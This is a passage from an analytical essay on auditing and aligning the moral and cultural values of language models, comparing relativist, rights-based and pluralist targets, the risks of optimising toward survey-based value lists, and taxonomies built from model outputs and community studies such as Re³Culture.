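A relativist holds that moral claims are true or false only relative to a society's standards. On this view, if most people in a country judge homosexuality to be wrong, it is wrong there, and a foreign company has no higher standard by which to correct them. Relativists take seriously the long history of outsiders who mistook their own customs for universal truths. But they have to say which society's standards count, and the teenager belongs to a country, a generation, perhaps a church and perhaps a circle of gay friends. Relativism also implies that reformers are mistaken until they persuade a majority. And the rule that companies should follow local standards everywhere looks like a universal moral rule, which a relativist can't easily defend.

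Someone can defend matching without relativism by arguing that self-government entitles the people of a country to decide what chatbots teach there, just as they decide what goes into schoolbooks. This argument is stronger than the relativist one, but it supports matching chatbots to laws and public decisions more than to survey averages. Nobody asked the survey's respondents how a chatbot should behave, and someone who disapproves of homosexuality might still not want a chatbot to condemn her gay nephew.

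A rights-based answer sets limits that no majority can override. Zhou and colleagues report that 91% of people in New Zealand said it is never justifiable for a man to beat his wife, compared with 23% in Tajikistan. A developer who accepts human rights has a reason not to train a model to match Tajikistan's figure, even if it is accurate. Governments from many regions have endorsed human rights declarations, so this standard is also harder to dismiss as one company's opinion.

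Developers can't assume that a model that more closely resembles Western countries will respect human rights better. Zhou and colleagues checked models' answers against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found violations in 11.9% of GPT-4's answers, 13.9% of GPT-3.5's, 14.0% of Qwen's, 14.7% of Llama-3's and 15.6% of BLOOM's. Llama-3 resembled Western countries more than Qwen did but had slightly more violations. Under the Southeast Asian declaration, GPT-3.5 had the highest violation rate, 16.7%.

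Rights also settle only part of the hard case. The Universal Declaration does not mention sexual orientation, so whether it applies here depends on how people interpret its articles on equality and privacy. Rights mainly govern how people treat each other, so a man who privately thinks homosexuality is never justifiable has not violated anyone's rights. A rights-based developer has good reason to stop a chatbot from helping the father force a "cure" on his son, but can't use rights to derive a rating from 1 to 10 of how justifiable homosexuality is. Even the people who checked Zhou and colleagues' results disagreed about whether reluctance to live next door to certain groups violates rights or is a personal preference.

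Pluralists want models to make room for several reasonable views. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents the range of reasonable answers to a question.
- Steerable pluralism: the model adopts a particular perspective when someone asks for it.
- Distributional pluralism: the model's answers vary in the same proportions as a population's.

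Distributional pluralism suits simulated surveys, but it gives the teenager his one chance in ten. Overton pluralism would give him several views at once, but the developer would have to decide which views are reasonable. A developer who includes disapproval of homosexuality but leaves out approval of wife-beating has applied a moral standard, probably one based on rights.

Steerable pluralism leaves the choice to the user, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system does. For personal advice, this seems the most defensible option, within limits set by rights, because users don't have to accept advice based on their country's average opinion. But it isn't neutral either, because it puts individual choice first, the standard Inglehart and Welzel used to judge societies. Parents who think a family or a church should guide a teenager's moral views would see the system as favoring the opposite view.

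*Model vs. User* (2026) states that value alignment has "no unique ground truth". That is a good reason to distrust any single target, but some targets are still better than others, since people who disagree about homosexuality can still agree that a chatbot shouldn't mock a teenager about it.

### Predicting judgments and applying norms

A developer who has found the right population may still train the wrong ability. Matching methods train a model to predict a population's judgments, which Kierans and colleagues call the value problem, but not to derive a judgment validly from a moral theory, which they call the norm problem.

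If a hospital could save many lives by secretly testing a vaccine on one unwilling patient, a utilitarian who expected enough benefit would approve. A Kantian would refuse because the test uses the patient merely as a means. A virtue ethicist would ask what a compassionate doctor would do, and might look for volunteers instead. All three could get the same high score for care, so training a model to reach that score does not determine which verdict it will give.

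Fairness is just as ambiguous. Kierans and colleagues point out that equality, equity, proportionality and fair procedure all count as fairness, even though they can require dividing the same money differently. The 2023 questionnaire helps by separating equality from proportionality, but high scores on both still don't determine which should take priority when a hard-working heir and a needy one claim the same house.

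A model trained on enough human judgments might pick up some of the reasoning behind them, since people often judge for good reasons. But training a model to match those judgments rewards it for reproducing a population's mistakes as much as its insights. If most people overlook a relevant feature of a case, a model that notices it and changes its verdict moves further from the target.

### What optimization adds

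If a questionnaire leaves out honesty, an auditor who uses it merely overlooks differences in honesty, but a developer who trains a model on it can make the model less honest. Suppose training minimises

L = (m₁ − t₁)² + (m₂ − t₂)² + … + (m_k − t_k)²,

where the m's are the model's scores on the k listed values and the t's are the targets. If honesty is not on the list, L is the same however honest the model becomes. Any change in honesty that happens to bring the other scores closer to their targets will therefore stay. Developers can limit such drift by penalising large departures from the original model or by running separate safety tests. The penalty protects only what the model already did well, and the tests work only for values that somebody thought to test.

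Including a value in the taxonomy doesn't guarantee that it affects an answer's score. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses BaseAlign, an earlier method that gives each of Schwartz's values a target between −1 and 1. The original version of BaseAlign leaves out any value that measures between −0.3 and 0.3 in the model's output. This is partly reasonable, because an answer about spreadsheets shouldn't be penalized for ignoring tradition. But if the target for tradition is 0.8, an answer that measures 0.4 is penalized for being 0.4 away from it, while an answer that measures 0.1 receives no penalty. The model can therefore score better by barely mentioning tradition than by giving it moderate support.

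*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) warns that systems optimised towards a fixed list of values may over-represent some moral and cultural perspectives, and recommends also using alternative lists and independent evaluators. Independent evaluation matters because a model trained on a questionnaire can learn the expected answers without any wider change in its values. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* guarded against this by training on other questions and testing on the one about God. A developer who trains on all ten of the map's questions can no longer use the map to check for that wider change.

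Training on survey averages also ties a model to the years when the survey was done. The latest completed wave of the World Values Survey ran from 2017 to 2022. Suppose a country's average score on homosexuality was 4 in 2018 and rises by 0.1 a year. In 2028 the average will be 5, but a model trained on the 2018 figure will still answer 4. If many people ask that model for advice, it might even slow the change, though nobody has shown this. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that treating country averages as ground truth "fixes a partial view as the reference".

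Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system can adapt when a person changes their mind, because it uses their profile each time they ask a question and they can retake the questionnaire. But the company has to keep a record of what each user cares about most. The researchers warn that someone could use this record to manipulate users with messages tailored to persuade each of them.

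## Taxonomies built from data or by the communities studied

Developers who don't want to inherit Schwartz's or Hofstede's assumptions can look for categories elsewhere. Some researchers have collected value words from models' own outputs and grouped them statistically. Others have asked members of a community what matters to them in concrete situations. Both methods fix faults in the older taxonomies, but the researchers still had to decide what to count, merge and name.

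### Lists drawn from what models write

The largest such list comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, started with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to make subjective judgments. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and name the values in the assistant's replies in one to four words each, which produced 3,307 different labels. An algorithm grouped similar labels into 266 clusters, then those into 26, and those into five.

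Biedma, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Norms*, asked models directly to name the values behind their responses, using prompts such as "If my responses are based on certain values, the terms are as follows". They ran more than 30 models under various settings to get 525 "respondents". From 43,884 words of answers they extracted 197 value terms, which they grouped by how often the terms occurred together and how similar their meanings were.

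*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* pooled four existing collections of model outputs, including value words from Biedma and colleagues. The researchers found 1,183 different values and removed near-duplicates, leaving 123. They scored 33 models under 21 instructions, making 693 combinations, and used principal component analysis to group the values.

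| Study | Raw material | Value terms | Top-level categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 308,210 conversations with Claude | 3,307 | Practical, epistemic, social, protective, personal |
| Biedma and colleagues | Answers from 525 model respondents | 197 | Competence, character, integrity |
| *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* | Four collections of outputs, then scores for 693 model-instruction pairs | 123 | Social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence, rationality |

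These lists include values that the older taxonomies mostly leave out. In Anthropic's data, practical values and epistemic values (those about knowledge and reasoning) together made up 53.6% of the values Claude expressed. Few of the human frameworks that Huang and colleagues examined have anything like "logical coherence". An auditor who relied on Schwartz's questionnaire could easily miss that a new version of a chatbot had become careless with evidence.

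But the lists group values differently. Biedma and colleagues put accuracy under competence, while in the five-factor system it falls under social responsibility, alongside empathy and teamwork. What an accurate chatbot gets credit for therefore depends on the list used. The studies used different models and methods, so some differences are to be expected. Still, an auditor who picks one of these lists can't claim that the data alone determined the categories.

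### What counts as a value

Huang and colleagues define an AI value as any normative consideration that guides how a model settles on a response. This is much broader than Schwartz's definition of values as guiding principles in a person's life. In one of the public chat logs they used to demonstrate their method, a user wanted shorter titles for products such as an artificial pudding cake. The extractor labeled the assistant's values as helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence.

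As expected with such a broad definition, the most common values were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations) and professionalism (22.9%). Huang and colleagues considered leaving out the helpfulness that people expect of any assistant, but kept it because it makes up so much of what Claude expresses. Either choice is reasonable, but leaving it out would have made the practical category smaller.

They also acknowledge a problem with requests for value-laden text. If a user asks for a prayer and Claude writes one, it is unclear whether Claude has expressed religious devotion. If that counts as devotion, a chatbot with many devout users will look more devout than an identical chatbot with few, and an audit comparing the two would partly measure differences between their users.

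The choice of label can also involve a value judgment. In another of the public conversations, a user asked an assistant to prove that Islam forbids currency trading. The assistant replied that scholars disagree and suggested asking one. The extractor recorded epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise. The user asked twice without getting a ruling and might have recorded evasiveness. Human reviewers accepted the extracted values in 98.8% of a sample of 80 conversations, but a reviewer can agree that "neutrality" fits without considering whether a less flattering word fits as well. Huang and colleagues did not test how often reviewers agreed with each other, and they warn that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness in its own conversations.

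### Merging and naming

Anthropic's list has five top-level categories because Huang and colleagues told the algorithm to produce five. They also reviewed every cluster by hand and rewrote names that seemed unclear, wordy or inaccurate. They built the taxonomy from observations instead of a theory of human values, which they say was partly to reduce cultural and ideological bias. But they still had to decide how finely to divide the results and what to call them.

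Biedma and colleagues used GPT-4 for the naming to "eschew subjective biases". This prevents the researchers from choosing flattering names. But GPT-4 learned its vocabulary from human writing, and OpenAI then trained it to answer in ways people approve of, so its choice of "integrity" still reflects human judgment.

Factor names matter most when someone trains a model on them. In the five-factor system, risk-taking covers boldness, adventure and thrill-seeking, but also creativity, scientific progress, freedom of speech, autonomy and pleasure. Safety, stability and tradition count against it. Someone else could have called this factor "openness" or "independence".

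The system's creators derived alignment targets from about 16,000 pairs of responses in which people had preferred one to the other. On a scale from −1 to 1, risk-taking got a target of −1 and the other four factors got 1. For Schwartz's ten values, the same procedure gave self-direction a target of 0 and hedonism a target of 1. Following the same human preferences, a developer using Schwartz's list would therefore train a model to favour pleasure as strongly as possible, while one using the new list would train it against a factor that includes pleasure. How much support for free speech or autonomy the second model would lose depends on what the language model that scores its answers rates as risk-taking.

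The researchers argue that their system describes models better than Schwartz's does. On one standard index of fit, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.68, against 0.56 for Schwartz's four broad groups and 0.23 for his ten values. But researchers usually look for about 0.90, and the new system did slightly worse than both versions of Schwartz's on another common measure. The new system also predicted which of two models was safer 87% of the time, compared with 81% for the four groups, although the margins of error overlap. These results give a developer some reason to prefer the new categories, but don't show that they are the natural ones.

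Schwartz's theory also shaped the new system, as 20 of the 21 instructions given to the models told them to emphasise particular values, using prompts based on his theory. These instructions can bias the structure. The creators argue that they don't, because telling a model to favour power doesn't determine how power correlates with self-direction. But correlations come from differences between the subjects, which the instructions were there to create. If an instruction to obey all rules makes models stress both order and punctuality, these values will tend to rise together in the data, whether or not they do in models without the instruction.

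The creators also used Schwartz's circle as a standard, criticising Biedma and colleagues partly because correlations derived with their method contradicted it. This is a strange objection from researchers who want a value system made for language models, since such a system might have a different structure.

Lists drawn from outputs avoid one problem of the cultural map because they don't include a theory of how societies progress. Readers and researchers can still rank the values. Huang and colleagues called rare values such as "dominance" and "amorality" undesirable and used them to find possible jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. That is a good use of the list, and few people would defend amorality in a chatbot, but the researchers' judgment did not come from the data, which record only how often Claude expressed each value.

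### Asking people about concrete situations

Researchers have to ask people in Japan or Singapore what they care about, because a developer can't learn this from a list of the values Claude expresses. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to create a dataset called Re³Culture. The participants filled in Schwartz's 21-question survey and Hofstede's module, then answered the kind of practical questions people ask chatbots about matters such as family, work and religion.

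For each question, participants picked the values that mattered from a list, added any that were missing and ranked them. Then they wrote an answer and described responses that people should avoid. They did this twice, once for what they believed their community expected and once for their own view. National surveys rarely separate the two, but a chatbot needs data on community expectations to report them and may need data on personal views to give personal advice.

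The researchers used these answers to test whether a questionnaire predicts what people prioritise in practice. When a participant had ranked one of Schwartz's values above another in a particular situation, they checked whether that person's questionnaire put the two in the same order. It did about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Averages by topic help explain why. On questions about law, rights and social justice, conformity had more weight than self-direction (0.201 against 0.153). On questions about personal life choices, self-direction had about three times as much weight as conformity (0.361 against 0.115). A woman who thinks people should obey traffic laws may still tell her nephew to ignore the family and become a musician, and a single score for conformity can't represent both opinions.

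The 53% figure probably understates how accurate questionnaires can be. A language model translated participants' own value terms into Schwartz's ten, and any mistakes it made would push the result towards 50%. The researchers had also selected questions that involved real trade-offs, where a person's general priorities are least likely to determine the answer. But even if the questionnaire's advantage over guessing were twice as large, the questionnaire would be right only 56% of the time. A developer who trains a model to match questionnaire scores therefore has little reason to expect the model to give the advice those respondents would give.

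Yao and colleagues also kept each participant's answers separate instead of publishing one profile per country. They found that demographic groups within a community differed about as much as the four communities did. This partly addresses the objections to national averages, although the four communities are still countries, and participants had to be somewhat familiar with chatbots.

### Who chose the questions

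Participants could choose only among the questions left after several filters had removed most of the candidates. The candidates came from chat logs and existing datasets. GPT-5.2 removed questions that facts alone could answer and questions that seemed unrealistic. Language models then answered the remaining questions while playing members of different cultures, and only questions whose answers differed enough were kept.

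In the last filter, a language model checked whether each question engaged the theories of Schwartz, Hofstede, Inglehart or the GLOBE study of managers. The model's instructions required a question to engage at least one recognised dimension, while the published algorithm required it to be relevant to all four theories. Under either rule, no question outside these frameworks could reach participants. Participants could add missing values while answering, but only to questions that had passed the filter, so the frameworks limited what the communities could say.

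The filter for cultural differences has a similar effect. If people in all four countries agreed that a driver should stop to help an injured stranger, the filter would probably remove a question about it, even if everyone thought it was among the most important. Participants also had to rate a question's cultural distinctiveness at 4 or higher before answering it. A developer who treated the remaining questions as a full account of each community's morality would exaggerate how much the communities disagree.

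Using models to play members of a culture is also risky. Yao and colleagues found that simulated participants varied less than real ones and resembled adults under 45 more closely than older people. Yet they used such simulations to choose which questions to show real people. The comparison cultures came from groups with names such as "East Asian Collectivism" and "American Individualism", which describe the expected answers.

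Human reviewers then checked the responses and sent back statements about community expectations that they considered clearly inaccurate, stereotyped or typical of only a very small minority. That makes sense for a record of what a community generally expects, but the reviewers have to decide which minorities are too small. They also flagged participants whose personal and community answers were too similar in more than 80% of cases. This rule catches people who copy their answers to save time, but also people who really do share their community's opinions.

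The researchers filtered for a practical reason. Participants would have needed far more time to invent good questions, and the quality would have varied. The researchers could easily check what the filters exclude by asking a small group in each country to write questions from scratch, running those questions through the filters and publishing the ones that fail. If people in one country kept writing about a concern that no framework covered, the researchers would know what they had missed.

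Yao and colleagues also asked people in the four countries whether chatbots need cultural alignment, and more than 80% thought it at least somewhat necessary. This is some evidence that users want models to fit their culture, which researchers in most studies assume without asking. It doesn't show that users want a chatbot to share the average opinion.

### Scoring the reasons as well as the answer

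Two people can reach the same conclusion for different reasons. In Re³Culture, a participant in Singapore and another in China both thought media companies should be held responsible for spreading misinformation. The participant in Singapore stressed accuracy and whether claims could be checked, while the one in China stressed harm to society and public order. A multiple-choice audit would record that they agreed. But if a newspaper had an accurate report that might cause a panic, the Singapore participant's reasoning would favour publishing it, while the other participant's might not.

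People's ratings of chatbot responses are no better at revealing such reasons. Yao and colleagues analysed the explanations people gave for preferring one response to another in conversations about values or controversies. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the person's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness.

An alternative is to evaluate the reasoning itself. CURE, a 2025 framework for testing cultural understanding, gives models situations in context and scores their reasoning. This kind of interpretive evaluation suits questions with several acceptable answers, and a model's answer can include considerations that no questionnaire lists. It is also closer to what users need, since someone who asks for advice usually wants to know the reasons behind it.

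But whoever scores the reasoning needs a standard for good reasoning. Suppose a model explains that a son should take over the family shop "because his father asked him to". A grader who expects the answer to weigh the benefits and harms to both men will give it a low mark. In a family where a father's request settles the matter, it may be a complete explanation, and listing the benefits could even seem disrespectful. A rubric that rewards weighing individual interests makes the audit favour one view of morality, just as a questionnaire that leaves out obedience does. Auditors can reduce this risk by having people from the relevant community write the rubric and by publishing examples of high-scoring and low-scoring answers.

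### Using several frameworks at once

An auditor can also avoid depending on one framework by combining several. Researchers did this with Q methodology in a study at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. In this method, people sort statements into a grid, usually with a few places at each end for the statements they agree or disagree with most and many places in the middle. The researcher then looks for people who sorted the statements similarly, rather than for statements that go together. This can reveal groups of people who combine, say, strict views about family with liberal views about politics, even if no existing dimension allows for that combination.

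The researcher still chooses the statements, and combining frameworks can change how much each concern counts without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose an auditor pools Schwartz's ten values, the six moral foundations of 2023 and Hofstede's six dimensions, and averages the differences between a model and a population across all 22 scores. Deference appears three times, as conformity, authority and power distance, so its share of the total rises from 10% on Schwartz's list to about 14% (3 of 22). The share of universalism falls from 10% to under 5%.

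The same thing can happen in a Q sort. If a third of the statements are about obedience, people who disagree about obedience will be put in different groups even if they agree on most other things. Researchers can remove overlapping statements, but then they have to decide whether respecting a boss and respecting a parent are the same concern. Combining frameworks can't recover a value that all of them omit.

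### Stating the assumptions

None of these methods removes every value judgment, so auditors should say which judgments their results depend on. They should name the framework and its version, identify the people whose scores form the baseline and when they were surveyed, and state whether they consider either end of a scale better.

Take the company auditor from the first section, who wrote that a chatbot undervalues authority. A more informative version would be:

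On a questionnaire that scores respect for authority from 0 to 10, the chatbot averaged 3, and a national sample of adults surveyed in 2022 averaged 6. If the chatbot ought to answer as those adults did, its score is three points too low.

Someone can accept all of this and still think that a chatbot for filing complaints against officials shouldn't defer to them. The wording follows the conditional form that Peters defends, applied here to an audit. A table made from the report would preserve the condition if the column were headed "Distance from 2022 national sample" rather than "Bias".

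The auditor should then check whether the verdict depends on the framework, as Alexandrova recommends for definitions of well-being. Suppose the auditor gives the chatbot three more questionnaires and divides each gap by the standard deviation among the human respondents to make the results comparable.

| Scale | What it asks about | Chatbot's gap from the national sample |
|---|---|---|
| Authority (Moral Foundations Questionnaire) | Respect for authority and tradition | −1.2 |
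| Conformity (Schwartz) | Restraint and following rules | −0.8 |
| Power distance (Hofstede) | Relations with bosses | +0.1 |

In this invented case, the chatbot is less deferential than the national sample on two scales but not on the one about work, so the auditor can no longer say that the chatbot undervalues authority in general. If the company sells the chatbot to employers, it may need only the result on deference to bosses.

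Three matching results would have made the general claim more convincing, though not as much as three independent tests would, because the authority and conformity scales both include questions about obedience. The auditor should also choose the scales before seeing any results, because someone who tries enough frameworks will eventually find one that makes almost any chatbot look biased.

Publishing the detailed data helps others run checks the auditor didn't think of. Anthropic released its full list of values and how often each appeared, so a researcher who dislikes its five categories can group the values differently and see what changes.

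### What disclosure leaves open

Critics can object that disclosure only postpones the decision, because a company that reads the rewritten sentence about authority still has to decide whether to retrain its chatbot. Disclosure could even help a company that doesn't want to change anything. If an auditor reports distances from the world average, the users' country and the developer's country without recommending any of them, the company can advertise whichever distance makes its chatbot look best.

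The objection is right that someone has to choose a baseline. An auditor whose job is to give advice should therefore recommend one and defend it, instead of only listing several. Disclosing the baseline lets other people challenge it, which they can't do if they see only a score labelled "bias". A customer who reads that the target is a national average from 2022 can ask why it isn't the average for her region, or why the chatbot should match any average at all.

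A harder problem is that auditors can disclose only what they have noticed. The five-factor paper lists every value in each factor and the training target for each factor. But a reader has to compare two tables in the appendix to see that the "risk-taking" factor, which has a target of −1, includes freedom of speech. A developer who reads only the factor's name will probably think that reducing it is an obvious safety measure.
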